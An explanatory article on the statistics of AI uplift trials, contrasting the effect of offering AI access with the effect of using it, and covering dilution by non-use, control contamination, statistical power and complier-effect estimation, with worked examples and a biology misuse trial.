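# Effect of AI Access versus Effect of AI Use in Uplift Trials

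## What an uplift trial measures when some participants do not use the AI

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures *uplift*, the improvement in people's performance at a task caused by an AI model, compared with the same people working without it. Most are randomised controlled trials, which assign access to the model at random. Researchers have run uplift studies on software development, legal work and customer service, and on tasks that stand in for serious misuse, such as laboratory biology and computer hacking. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that the name is slightly misleading, because some of these trials find no improvement.

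### Why developers and governments run uplift trials

Benchmarks and red-teaming are cheaper ways to test a model than uplift trials. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. It shows what the model can answer, but not whether a beginner would think to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer, or manage the physical work afterwards. In red-teaming, testers try to get a model to produce harmful material. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises stop once the harmful text appears, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what a motivated person could do using ordinary web search.

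That comparison matters because developers have built it into their safety policies. OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, where "counterfactual" means relative to what those novices would have managed anyway. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains how such commitments work. A company names in advance a capability that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy weapons of mass destruction. It then tests for that capability and uses the result to help decide on safeguards and release. One of the tests the Forum describes is an uplift trial under another name, in which novices attempt a simulated version of the dangerous task with and without a model.

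In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists uplift studies among the main kinds of AI evaluation. For advice on designing these studies, it refers readers to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). The American research institute RAND wrote that guide partly for companies with evaluation duties under the EU AI Act. A separate RAND study of hacking, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recommends that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models provide.

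### The two arms

An arm of a trial is a group of participants assigned to the same conditions. A misuse trial usually has two arms, one with access to the internet and the other with access to both the internet and AI.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, 76 to the internet arm and 77 to the AI arm, and gave both arms the same tasks and the same laboratory for eight weeks. The internet arm had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but the researchers blocked large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) on the participants' laptops and on the network. The AI arm had the same websites plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A smaller pilot with the same structure, *Measuring skill-based uplift from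 AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone.

The comparison arm gets internet access because a real attacker already has it. Removing it would understate what people can do without AI and so overstate the AI's effect. Comparison arms vary, and Paskov and colleagues heard of some with access to human experts or other software. An uplift figure is therefore relative to the resources the comparison arm had. Vaccaro and colleagues would also add a third condition, in which the AI does the task alone, to check whether the human contributes anything beyond passing on the model's output.

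In the biology trial, participants in the AI arm could use any of the available models, but they didn't have to. They also had YouTube and could watch videos instead. The researchers therefore randomised access to the models rather than use of them.

### Assignment, use and outcome

Keeping the offer apart from its acceptance takes three variables for each participant:

- **Z** is assignment. Z = 1 for someone in the AI arm and Z = 0 for someone in the internet arm.
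- **D** is actual use. D = 1 if the person uses AI and D = 0 if not, under some stated definition of use.
- **Y** is the outcome, for instance 1 if the person completes the task and 0 if not.

The researchers set Z. The participant, for the most part, sets D.

Statisticians reason about cause and effect here with *potential outcomes*. Each participant has two, one for each arm of the trial, and the effect of the offer on that person is the difference between them. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the effect on an individual, and researchers have to compare groups instead.

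The same idea applies to use. Write D(1) for what a person would do if assigned to the AI arm, and D(0) for what the same person would do if assigned to the internet arm. Write Y(z, d) for the result the person would get under assignment z and use d. Then, for one person:

effect of the offer = Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))

effect of use = Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0), with assignment z held fixed

Someone who would ignore the AI in either arm has D(1) = D(0) = 0. The effect of the offer on this person is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), which is zero unless the offer changed something else, such as the person's morale. The effect of use could still be large, because using the chatbot might have turned a failed project into a successful one.

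Because Z is assigned at random, the two arms contain much the same mix of experts and beginners, enthusiasts and sceptics. Any remaining imbalance is due to chance, and standard statistics can quantify it. In symbols, Z is independent of D(0), D(1) and every Y(z, d). If the arms' average results differ by more than chance would explain, the offer caused the difference.

Comparing users with non-users within the AI arm can misstate the chatbot's effect. Suppose the AI arm has 100 people and the chatbot is useless for the task. Sixty well-organised people try it, and half of them pass because they are well organised. The other 40 never open it, and a quarter of them pass. Users beat non-users by 25 percentage points, even though the chatbot contributed nothing. The AI arm has 30 + 10 = 40 passes in total. The internet arm contains the same mix of people, so it also has about 40 passes, and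 comparing the two arms correctly shows an effect of about zero. If the people who turned to the chatbot were instead mostly those who were already stuck, comparing users with non-users could understate its effect.

This sorting is a familiar problem in studies without randomisation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, gives the example of early adopters who are more skilled or motivated than other people and so inflate AI's apparent benefit. Randomisation removes the problem from comparisons between the trial's arms, but not from comparisons within the AI arm, where participants still choose whether to use the AI.

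### Four types of participant

Since D(1) and D(0) can each be 0 or 1, there are four possible types of participant. For example, a trial might ask volunteers to write a letter appealing against a parking fine. The researchers give half of them a chatbot login and ask the other half not to use a chatbot.

| Type | Uses AI if offered, D(1) | Uses AI if not offered, D(0) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
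| Complier | 1 | 0 | A student who drafts the letter with the chatbot if the login arrives, and otherwise searches for a template |
| Always-user | 1 | 1 | An office worker with a chatbot on their own phone, who consults it whatever the researchers ask |
| Never-user | 0 | 0 | A retired clerk who trusts their own letters and leaves the login unopened |
| Defier | 0 | 1 | A contrarian who ignores the login if it comes, but sneaks a look at a chatbot if told to do without |

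Much of the statistical literature uses the terms "always-taker" and "never-taker", which refer to taking a medicine. Defiers are odd cases, and analysts usually assume that there are none.

Researchers cannot always tell which type a person is, because they see each person in only one arm. Someone who uses the chatbot in the AI arm may be a complier or an always-user, and someone who does not use it in the internet arm may be a complier or a never-user. But randomisation ensures that each type makes up about the same share of both arms.

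The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains the effect among compliers as the effect among those who actually used the AI system. That is correct if there are no always-users. Otherwise, the users in the AI arm include both compliers and people who would have used AI anyway.

A participant's type can change with the trial. The office worker with the phone is an always-user when the study runs online at home, but a complier in a laboratory where the network blocks every chatbot. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in AI trials than in drug trials, since a patient in the comparison group usually cannot get the drug. A participant's type also depends on what counts as use. If one prompt is enough, nearly everyone in an AI arm may be a user. The same guidelines suggest, as one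 possible definition of compliance, using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Someone who asked the chatbot a single question and then gave up on it would be a complier under the first definition but a never-user under the second.

### Estimands and estimators

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a trial is meant to estimate, including who it concerns and how the analysis treats departures from the plan. An *estimator* is the calculation researchers run on their data to estimate that quantity. In the parking trial, one estimand is how much the share of successful appeals among people like these volunteers would differ if all of them received the login rather than none. It counts everyone, whether or not they logged in. The obvious estimator is the success rate in the AI arm minus the success rate in the internet arm.

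Different estimators of the same estimand can give different results. For completion of the core sequence of laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues divided the AI arm's completion rate by the internet arm's and got 0.79. A statistical model that also used results from the separate tasks gave 1.32. Both estimates had wide margins of uncertainty. This is a disagreement about method, and more data would help to settle it.

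More data will not fix the mistake of using a sound estimator for the wrong estimand. The difference in success rates between the two arms is a good estimate of the effect of offering AI access. But when many participants who are offered access never log in, it will generally be a biased estimate of the effect of using the AI, however large the trial is. Under the guidelines, researchers should therefore choose the estimand before they collect data. Otherwise they could look at several effects afterwards and pick the one they like.

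### "Access" or "use"?

Published definitions of uplift do little to settle whether it means the effect of AI access or of AI use. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, quote a definition from Paskov and other co-authors under which uplift studies measure the effect of "access to and/or use of" a model. In their 2026 paper, Paskov and colleagues refer to the effects of "AI access" in the abstract and of "access to or use of" AI in the introduction. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions neither term, but refers to whether AI enhances "a user's ability", which seems to assume that the person uses the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues lean further towards use, describing a determined person "wielding" the model. Trial reports also mix the two. Hong and colleagues describe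 their study as a trial of the effect of "LLM use", but head their main result "LLM access".

Treating AI access and AI use as interchangeable is often harmless. If everyone in the AI arm uses the model and nobody in the internet arm does, the effect of offering AI is the same as the effect of using it. When take-up (the share of an arm that uses AI) is partial, the two effects can differ, and a reader has to guess which one the headline number describes.

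There are really three questions here:

1. What does offering people AI do to their performance?
2. What does using it do?
3. What would heavy, skilled use do?

Comparing the trial's arms directly estimates the effect of AI access. Estimating the effect of AI use requires further assumptions and a decision about which participants' use to study, since those who use the AI only when given access (compliers) may benefit more or less than never-users would have if they had used it.

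The third question concerns intensity of use, meaning how much and how well a participant uses AI, which a yes-or-no variable like D cannot express. For misuse, this may be the question people most want answered, because the worry is about a determined attacker rather than a typical volunteer. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues complained that studies blur how good people are at using AI for a task today with how good they would be after a few more years of practice. Another thought that someone who had never used generative AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants only four hours of training with LLMs before the trial.

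## The effect of offering access, and how non-use shrinks it

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the average effect of assignment to the arm offered AI, whether or not people go on to use it. Researchers estimate it by comparing the two arms exactly as they assigned them:

intention-to-treat effect = average Y when Z = 1, minus average Y when Z = 0

The calculation does not include actual use, D, so in the parking trial the retired clerk who never opened the login still counts in the AI arm, and the office worker who consulted a chatbot on their own phone still counts in the internet arm.

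### Origins in medical trials

The name comes from medicine, where patients often do not receive the treatment a trial assigns them. Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues (2023) trace the idea's history in a two-part article, *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received?* One of their earliest examples is a trial of a whooping cough vaccine that Joseph Bell began in Virginia in 1936. Bell offered the vaccine to one random group of children and not to another, but families in the first group could refuse it and families in the second could get a vaccine elsewhere. Bell saw no way to regroup the children by what they had actually received and still have random groups, so he compared the original groups. In an uplift trial, people can likewise ignore a chatbot that researchers give them or find one that researchers withhold.

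By 1959 statisticians were defending the practice as a general principle. At a conference in Vienna, Peter Armitage gave the example of a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for cancer. Surgeons sometimes find during an operation that the tumour is inoperable. Doctors are less likely to discover this in the radiotherapy arm, so dropping inoperable patients would remove some of the sickest people from the surgery arm alone and make surgery look better than it is. Austin Bradford Hill, who chaired the conference, put the phrase "intention to treat" into his statistics textbook two years later.

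### The case for analysing by assignment

The strongest reason for the practice is that it keeps the groups that randomisation created. Chalmers and colleagues reproduce the two-year death rates from a trial of coronary bypass surgery, analysed in three ways:

| Who is compared | Deaths with medical treatment | Deaths with surgery | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by assigned treatment | 29 of 373 (7.8%) | 21 of 395 (5.3%) | 0.17 |
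| Only patients who received their assigned treatment | 27 of 323 (8.4%) | 15 of 369 (4.1%) | 0.018 |
| Everyone, by treatment received | 33 of 349 (9.5%) | 17 of 419 (4.1%) | 0.003 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the treatments were equally good. The gap could easily be due to chance when patients are analysed by the treatment they were assigned, but the other two analyses make surgery look clearly better.

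Of the 395 patients assigned to surgery, 26 did not have it, and six of those 26 (23%) died. Leaving the 26 out of the analysis makes surgery look safer, and counting them as medical patients also makes medical treatment look more dangerous. But some of the six may have died while waiting for the operation or been too ill to have it, in which case their deaths are not evidence against medical treatment. Something similar could happen in an uplift trial if the people who never open the chatbot are mostly those who have given up on the task.

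A second argument for measuring the effect of offering access is that it matches a real choice. Armitage pointed out that a doctor can choose to attempt surgery but cannot choose for it to succeed, since some patients turn out to be inoperable in ordinary practice, just as in a trial. Similarly, a company can choose whether to release a model, but it cannot make people use it.

The calculation also doesn't require a record of who used the AI, so incomplete chat logs can't affect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this calculation the primary analysis.

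Richard Feinman criticized the principle, asking why anyone would include data from people "who are not in the experiment". His objection holds only if the experiment is about the treatment itself. If it is about the offer, people who turned the offer down are still part of the experiment. The French statistician Daniel Schwartz was more moderate. He would accept the analysis if the trial's protocol had defined the whole strategy, including departures, as the subject of study. Otherwise, he saw departures as a sign of poor research. Researchers can meet his condition by stating their estimand in advance.

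Readers should also check that an analysis labelled intention to treat really is one. *What is meant by 'intention to treat' analysis?* (Hollis and Campbell, 1999) surveyed the randomised trials that four leading medical journals published in 1997. Of the 119 reports that mentioned intention to treat, 12 had excluded patients who never started the assigned treatment. The equivalent in an uplift trial would be to drop everyone who never logged in.

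### What an offer of AI includes

An intention-to-treat effect is the effect of everything that differs between the arms. Offering AI usually changes more than one thing, and it changed several in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues.

If only the AI arm learns how to write prompts, the trial measures the combined effect of AI access and the training. Hong and colleagues trained both arms, so their result is the effect of AI access on people with some training, which may differ from the effect on people with none. The 2026 guidelines advise researchers not to bundle AI with extra training or a better interface.

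Participants could switch between the three companies' models or run several at once. The researchers had the models' safety classifiers turned off and blocked access to other companies' models. Because participants were offered a choice of models, the result does not isolate the effect of any one model.

**Models released during the trial.** GPT-5 was added to the available models about two weeks before the end of the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 was added in the final week. Paskov and colleagues explain that a change reaching the whole AI arm at once does not necessarily invalidate the comparison, but it changes what the trial measures. The estimate becomes the effect of access to a changing set of models over a particular summer. A change that reaches only some participants is a bigger problem, because people in the same arm then receive different treatments. Developers can also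 alter a model without announcing it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still planning its study.

The AI arm in the biology trial ran fewer internet searches than the internet arm. The effect of offering access is therefore what people gained from the chatbot minus what they lost by searching less. A chatbot that gives good answers could still produce no uplift if it replaces equally good videos and web pages.

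Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may affect how hard they try. Someone in the AI arm may try harder because success seems possible, or try less because the chatbot seems to be handling the task. Hong and colleagues hid the arm assignments from the people who assessed the results, but could not hide them from the participants.

None of this biases the intention-to-treat effect as an estimate of what the whole offer does, but it becomes a problem when a reader attributes the effect to one part of the offer.

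### When a participant stops using the AI

Drug regulators have a detailed vocabulary for departures from a trial's plan, set out in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020). Regulators and drug companies agree on common rules through the ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation. Japan's regulator, the PMDA, also publishes the addendum.

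Its central concept is the *intercurrent event*, something that happens after treatment begins and affects what the outcome means or whether it exists. In an uplift trial, this could be abandoning the chatbot or, in the internet arm, secretly using one. If someone stops using the chatbot but keeps working on the task, researchers can still record the result and must decide how to count it. Leaving the study is different because the result may then be missing.

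ICH E9(R1) lists five strategies for handling an intercurrent event, and each one defines a different estimand. Suppose a participant in an eight-week trial stops using the chatbot in week three, continues with web searches alone, and completes the task in week seven.

| Strategy | What the analysis uses | How it counts this participant |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The final result, whatever happened along the way | As a success |
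| Hypothetical | The result the person would have had without stopping | As an unknown, which a statistical model must fill in |
| Composite | An outcome that includes the event, for instance by treating stopping as failure | As a failure |
| While on treatment | Results up to the moment of stopping | By the progress made before stopping in week three |
| Principal stratum | Only people who would keep using the AI if offered it | Not at all |

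The treatment policy strategy corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect. It requires researchers to keep assessing people who stop using the chatbot, since their results count as much as anyone's. EIWG (2025), a working group on estimands, reports the view that this strategy can cover events that nobody listed in advance, while other strategies require researchers to name each event. That would be useful in AI trials, where a new model can be released or refusals can suddenly rise halfway through.

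A hypothetical strategy needs a clear scenario. If the participant stopped using the AI because the company's servers failed, it makes sense to ask what would have happened had the servers stayed up. If the participant stopped because the answers were bad, the scenario is less clear, because it could mean that someone made them continue or that the answers were better. The guideline takes a similar view of patients who stop a drug because of side effects. Imagining that they had continued is often of little use, since being unable to tolerate a drug may itself be evidence that it will not help.

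The composite strategy could suit a company that wants to know whether customers can rely on its product from start to finish. It fits misuse badly, because an attacker can learn something from a chatbot, stop using it and still succeed.

Counting results only up to the moment people stop using the AI makes the two arms hard to compare. Some people in the AI arm would have three weeks of results, while people in the internet arm would have eight, because they have no assigned chatbot to stop using. The researchers would need an outcome that adjusts for time, such as steps completed per week, but even that would mislead if early steps were easier than later ones.

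The principal stratum strategy concerns people who *would* behave in a certain way. Researchers cannot see who in the internet arm would have kept using the chatbot if given access. Comparing persistent users with the whole internet arm would therefore mix the AI's effect with the effect of being persistent. Compliers are also a principal stratum, so the complier effect falls under this strategy.

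A trial can use different strategies for different outcomes. Hong and colleagues used a treatment policy strategy for completion of the core laboratory tasks, so they kept all 153 people in the analysis, including 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. They used a hypothetical strategy for the time people took to succeed. That analysis follows people only until the intercurrent event and treats what they would have done afterwards as unknown.

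The 2026 guidelines for AI trials mislabel the complier effect when they recommend it as a "sensitivity check" on the intention-to-treat effect. Under ICH E9(R1), a sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions behind an estimate while keeping the same estimand. The complier effect is a different estimand, so it can be much larger than the intention-to-treat effect without giving any reason to doubt the intention-to-treat estimate.

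### The dilution formula

The size of the difference depends on take-up. Let c, a and n be the shares of compliers, always-users and never-users. These shares add up to 1 if there are no defiers, and randomisation makes each about the same in both arms.

Never-users work without AI in either arm. If assignment affects the outcome only by changing AI use, which is the exclusion restriction, their average result is the same in both arms and cancels out when researchers subtract one arm from the other. Always-users work with AI in either arm, so their results cancel out too. Only compliers use AI in one arm and not in the other, and their average results differ by the complier effect. Since they make up a share c of each arm:

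intention-to-treat effect = c × complier effect

Researchers cannot identify the compliers one by one, but they can work out how many there are. Users in the AI arm are compliers plus always-users, a share of c + a. Users in the internet arm are always-users alone, a share of a. Subtracting the second share from the first leaves c. So:

**intention-to-treat effect = (take-up in the AI arm − take-up in the internet arm) × complier effect**

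Suppose that in the parking trial, every type of participant wins 10% of appeals without a chatbot and 30% with one. The complier effect is then 20 percentage points.

If each arm has 100 people and everyone offered the AI uses it, people in the AI arm win 30 appeals and people in the internet arm win 10. The intention-to-treat effect is then 20 percentage points, the same as the complier effect.

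Now suppose that only 60 people in the AI arm use the chatbot. They win 18 appeals, and the 40 who don't use it win 4, for a total of 22. The internet arm still wins 10. The intention-to-treat effect falls from 20 points to 12, which is 60% of its earlier size, although the chatbot helps its users as much as before.

The formula applies to differences between the arms. Ratios also shrink, but not necessarily in the same proportion. At full take-up the AI arm's success rate is 3 times the internet arm's, and at 60% take-up it is 2.2 times.

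The formula fails if the offer helps or harms people other than through their use of the chatbot. For example, if the login came with a leaflet on how to write a good appeal, even people who never opened the chatbot might do better. The same problem makes it risky to estimate the complier effect by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in take-up, which works only under certain conditions.

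### Control contamination

Control contamination is AI use by participants assigned to work without it. It also shrinks the measured effect, because it raises the internet arm's results.

Suppose 10 of the 100 people in the internet arm use a chatbot anyway. They win 3 appeals and the other 90 win 9, for 12 in total. If the AI arm still has 60% take-up and 22 wins, the intention-to-treat effect is 10 points, which matches the formula's (60% − 10%) × 20 points. Compliers are now only half of the participants, because 10% would use AI in either arm and so add nothing to the difference. Each percentage point of contamination (AI use in the internet arm) reduces the effect as much as a point of lost take-up in the AI arm.

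Contamination can be accidental, since some search engines put AI-written summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked both these summaries and chatbots, and kept the two arms in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet arm reported in exit surveys that they had occasionally used AI tools. The true number may be higher, since people do not always admit to breaking rules.

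Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested monitoring the internet arm and removing people who break the rules, or offering an amnesty after the trial to people who confess. An amnesty is a good way to measure contamination, but removing the people who confess is riskier because it takes always-users out of the internet arm and leaves their counterparts in the AI arm, where they can't be told apart from other users. If always-users tend to be more resourceful than other people, the arms no longer match. This is the same as Armitage's problem with inoperable patients. Hong and colleagues kept the four people in their main analysis and checked that excluding them did not change any conclusions.

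### Why non-use makes a trial less informative

A smaller effect is harder to distinguish from chance. The *power* of a trial is its probability of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% significance level. At that level, a treatment with no effect would produce a significant difference, in either direction, 5% of the time.

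If p₁ is the success rate that researchers expect in the AI arm and p₀ the rate in the internet arm, a standard approximation for the number of people they need in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The square brackets hold the variance, which measures how much individual results vary by chance. Applying this to the parking trial gives:

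| | Full take-up | 60% take-up | 60% take-up and 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the AI arm | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| Success in the internet arm | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Intention-to-treat effect | 20 points | 12 points | 10 points |
| People needed per arm | 59 | 143 | 218 |
| Power with only 59 per arm | 80% | 44% | 31% |

The bottom row shows the chance of detecting the chatbot's effect when researchers plan for full take-up and do not get it. They recruit 59 people per arm, expecting an 80% chance. With 60% take-up, the chance is less than half, and with contamination as well, it is less than one in three.

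The number of people a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in take-up, because the effect of offering access is proportional to that difference and the sample-size formula divides by the square of the effect. By this rule, a 60% difference in take-up multiplies the sample by about 2.8 (1 ÷ 0.6²), and a 50% difference multiplies it by 4.

The true multiples in the example are smaller, about 2.4 and 3.7, because non-use also changes the variance. The variance of a success-or-failure outcome is highest when the success rate is near 50% and lowest when nearly everyone succeeds or nearly everyone fails. When take-up falls to 60%, the AI arm's success rate drops from 30% to 22%, further from 50%, and the term in square brackets falls from 0.30 to 0.26. This lower variance slightly reduces the number of people needed. Contamination reverses part of that reduction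 by raising the internet arm's success rate from 10% to 12%, which brings the term up to 0.28.

The correction can also go the other way. If appeals succeeded 50% of the time without the chatbot and 70% with it, and take-up fell to 60%, the AI arm's success rate would move closer to 50%, and the multiple would be about 2.9 instead of 2.8.

Given these numbers, it is worth paying to increase take-up. In the original example, raising it from 60% to 80% without any contamination would cut the required sample from 143 people per arm to 87. Helping people log in may cost much less than recruiting another 112 participants. But that help then becomes part of the offer, so the trial no longer measures the effect of giving people a login and nothing else.

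### What a null result can mean

A trial with low take-up can easily miss a large effect on the people who use the AI. Suppose the parking trial has 100 people per arm but only 20% of the AI arm use the chatbot, with no contamination. The chatbot still raises users' success rate from 10% to 30%, but the intention-to-treat effect is only 4 points. A trial of this size has about a 14% chance of detecting that effect. It would need more than 1,000 people per arm for 80% power.

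Suppose this trial has exactly 10 successes in each arm. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −8 to +8 points. So offering the chatbot to people like these probably does not raise their success rate by more than about 8 points.

The result is weak evidence about the effect of use. Dividing the upper limit on the effect of access by the 20% take-up gives about 42 points, so the data are compatible with a chatbot that raises compliers' success rate from 10% to more than 50%. With full take-up, the same 10 successes in each arm would have ruled out a 20-point effect.

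The reason for the low take-up also matters. People may have ignored the chatbot because the login kept failing, in which case we learn little about the model. But if they tried it briefly and found it useless, low take-up is some evidence that the model does not help people like them, although a more skilled user might have got more out of it.

In an uplift trial for misuse, the reassuring result is that the AI makes no difference, and non-use pushes the estimate towards that result. In most drug trials, by contrast, the company wants to show that its product works. Patients who stop taking the drug tend to make that harder, so an intention-to-treat analysis is usually cautious. Drug regulators caution in their guideline that non-use can mislead in trials designed to show that two treatments are about equally good, because patients who stop or switch treatment can make the two arms look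 alike for reasons unrelated to the treatments. A developer who cites a null result as evidence of safety should therefore also report take-up in both arms.

It would also help to decide in advance how large an effect would be worrying, and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. A statistically non-significant result is not enough to rule out a worrying effect, because a trial that is small or diluted by non-use will often miss a real one.

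A trial can give an uninformative result even when almost everyone offered AI uses it. In the biology trial, 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm used the models at least once, while 4 of the 76 in the internet arm admitted to using AI, so take-up differed by about 92 percentage points. Dilution would have shrunk the effect by only about 8%, though this generously counts any use, regardless of how much or how well people used the models.

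The trial's bigger problem was that very few participants completed the core sequence of tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% in the internet arm and 40.4% in the AI arm, but only five people (6.6%) in the internet arm and four (5.2%) in the AI arm finished. The researchers later calculated that, with so few successes in the internet arm, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the AI arm's completion rate to the internet arm's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access could have done anything from cutting completion by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

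## The effect on those who use the AI because they were offered it

The *complier effect* is the average effect of AI use among compliers, the participants who use AI if a trial offers it to them and otherwise do not. In symbols:

complier effect = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with D(1) = 1 and D(0) = 0

Here Y(1) is the result a person would get with AI, and Y(0) is the result the same person would get without it, whichever arm they are in. Medical statisticians often call this effect the complier average causal effect (CACE). Economists call it the local average treatment effect (LATE). It is "local" because it describes only part of the trial's population.

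### From no-shows to compliers

Bloom (1984), in *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs*, asked how to estimate a programme's effect when some people assigned to it never take part. What evaluators now call the Bloom method rescales the intention-to-treat effect so that it refers only to people who took up the offer (U.S. Department of Labor, 2017). If no-shows gain nothing from the offer, the whole difference between the arms comes from the people who took part. In the parking trial with 60% take-up and no contamination, the 12-point effect of the offer comes from 60 people in every 100, so those people gain 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 points on average.

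That calculation assumes that nobody in the comparison arm gets the treatment. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) shows what researchers can learn when some people do. One of its examples is the Vietnam-era draft lottery, which assigned numbers to dates of birth to decide which American men the military would call up first. Some men served regardless of their number and others stayed out regardless, so comparing later earnings by lottery number shows the effect of military service on men who would have served with a low number but not with a high one.

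In 1996 Angrist and Imbens, now with the statistician Donald Rubin, restated the result in terms of compliers, always-users, never-users and defiers (Imbens, 2014, *Instrumental Variables*). Frangakis and Rubin generalised the idea in 2002 by dividing people into *principal strata* according to how each person would behave under each assignment. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) explains that an effect within a stratum is a causal effect because it compares two potential outcomes for the same people.

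### Calculating it

The usual estimator divides the effect of the offer on results by the effect of the offer on use:

complier effect = (average Y in the AI arm − average Y in the internet arm) ÷ (take-up in the AI arm − take-up in the internet arm)

This is the dilution formula rearranged. In the parking trial with contamination, the two groups differ by 10 points in success (22% against 12%) and by 50 points in take-up (60% against 10%). Dividing the first difference by the second gives 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 points, the effect built into the example.

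Researchers often get the same number from *two-stage least squares*, a pair of regressions. The first predicts use from assignment:

predicted use = 0.10 + 0.50 × Z

The second predicts the outcome from predicted use rather than actual use:

success rate = 0.10 + 0.20 × predicted use

The slope of 0.20 is the complier effect. Everyone in the same arm has the same predicted use, so the second regression ignores the choices that separate keen participants from reluctant ones. One advantage over dividing by hand is that researchers can add baseline measurements, such as prior experience, to both regressions. Economists call assignment an *instrumental variable* here because researchers use it only to estimate the effect of something else.

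### Compliers' success rates with and without AI

A 20-point gain could be a rise from 10% to 30% or from 70% to 90%. To know which, researchers need the compliers' success rate under each condition, which they can calculate by subtraction.

The AI users in the internet arm are all always-users, while those in the AI arm also include compliers. Subtracting the internet arm's successes with AI from the AI arm's therefore leaves the compliers' successes with AI. The non-users in the AI arm are all never-users, while those in the internet arm also include compliers, so subtracting the AI arm's successes without AI from the internet arm's leaves the compliers' successes without AI. Each arm of 100 has 50 compliers.

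| | AI arm | Internet arm | Compliers' successes | Compliers' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with AI | 18 | 3 | 18 − 3 = 15 | 15 ÷ 50 = 30% |
| Successes without AI | 4 | 9 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% |

Compliers are therefore 3 times as likely to succeed with the chatbot as without it. The ratio of the two arms' success rates is only 22 ÷ 12, or about 1.8.

Misuse trials often report their results as ratios. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with access to LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the first group had used the models, that nobody in the second had, and that compliers would have done as well without AI as the average participant. The ratio among compliers would then be 1 + 3.16 ÷ 0.8, or about 5. Dividing 4.16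 by 0.8 to get 5.2 would be wrong because a ratio of 1, not 0, means no effect.

### Why rescaling cannot rescue a null result

The complier effect is always at least as far from zero as the intention-to-treat effect, but calculating it won't make a non-significant result significant. As long as there are some compliers, one effect is zero exactly when the other is, so data too weak to show that one differs from zero are too weak to show it for the other. Dividing by the difference in take-up enlarges the estimate, but it also enlarges the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) by about the same factor.

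Imbens illustrates the calculation with an experiment on flu vaccination. Researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians, encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by an estimated 1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. The estimated complier effect is a much larger reduction of 12.5 points, but its standard error is 9.0. Both estimates are about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and neither is statistically significant.

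The result is similar in the biology trial, where take-up was high. On the task of keeping human cells alive, Hong and colleagues found success rates of 68.8% in the AI arm and 55.3% in the internet arm, a difference of 13.6 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 28.1. Dividing by the 92-point difference in take-up raises the estimate to about 14.8 points and widens the interval to about −2.0 to 30.5, which still includes zero.

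Dividing both ends of the interval like this treats take-up as known exactly. Two-stage least squares also allows for chance variation in take-up, so the tests of the offer's effect and the complier effect can disagree slightly. With 100 people per arm, the parking trial's 10-point effect is 1.90 standard errors from zero and its 20-point complier effect is 1.95, both just short of the usual 1.96 threshold. If a paper reports no sign of an effect of the offer but a clearly significant complier effect, readers may want to check whether the two analyses used the same people and baseline adjustments.

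The estimate also becomes less precise as the difference in take-up shrinks. With 100 people per arm and success rates like those in the parking trial, the effect of the offer has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The complier effect's margin is larger:

| Difference in take-up | Approximate 95% margin for the complier effect |
|---|---|
| 100 points | ±10 points |
| 50 points | ±20 points |
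| 20 points | ±50 points |
| 10 points | ±100 points |

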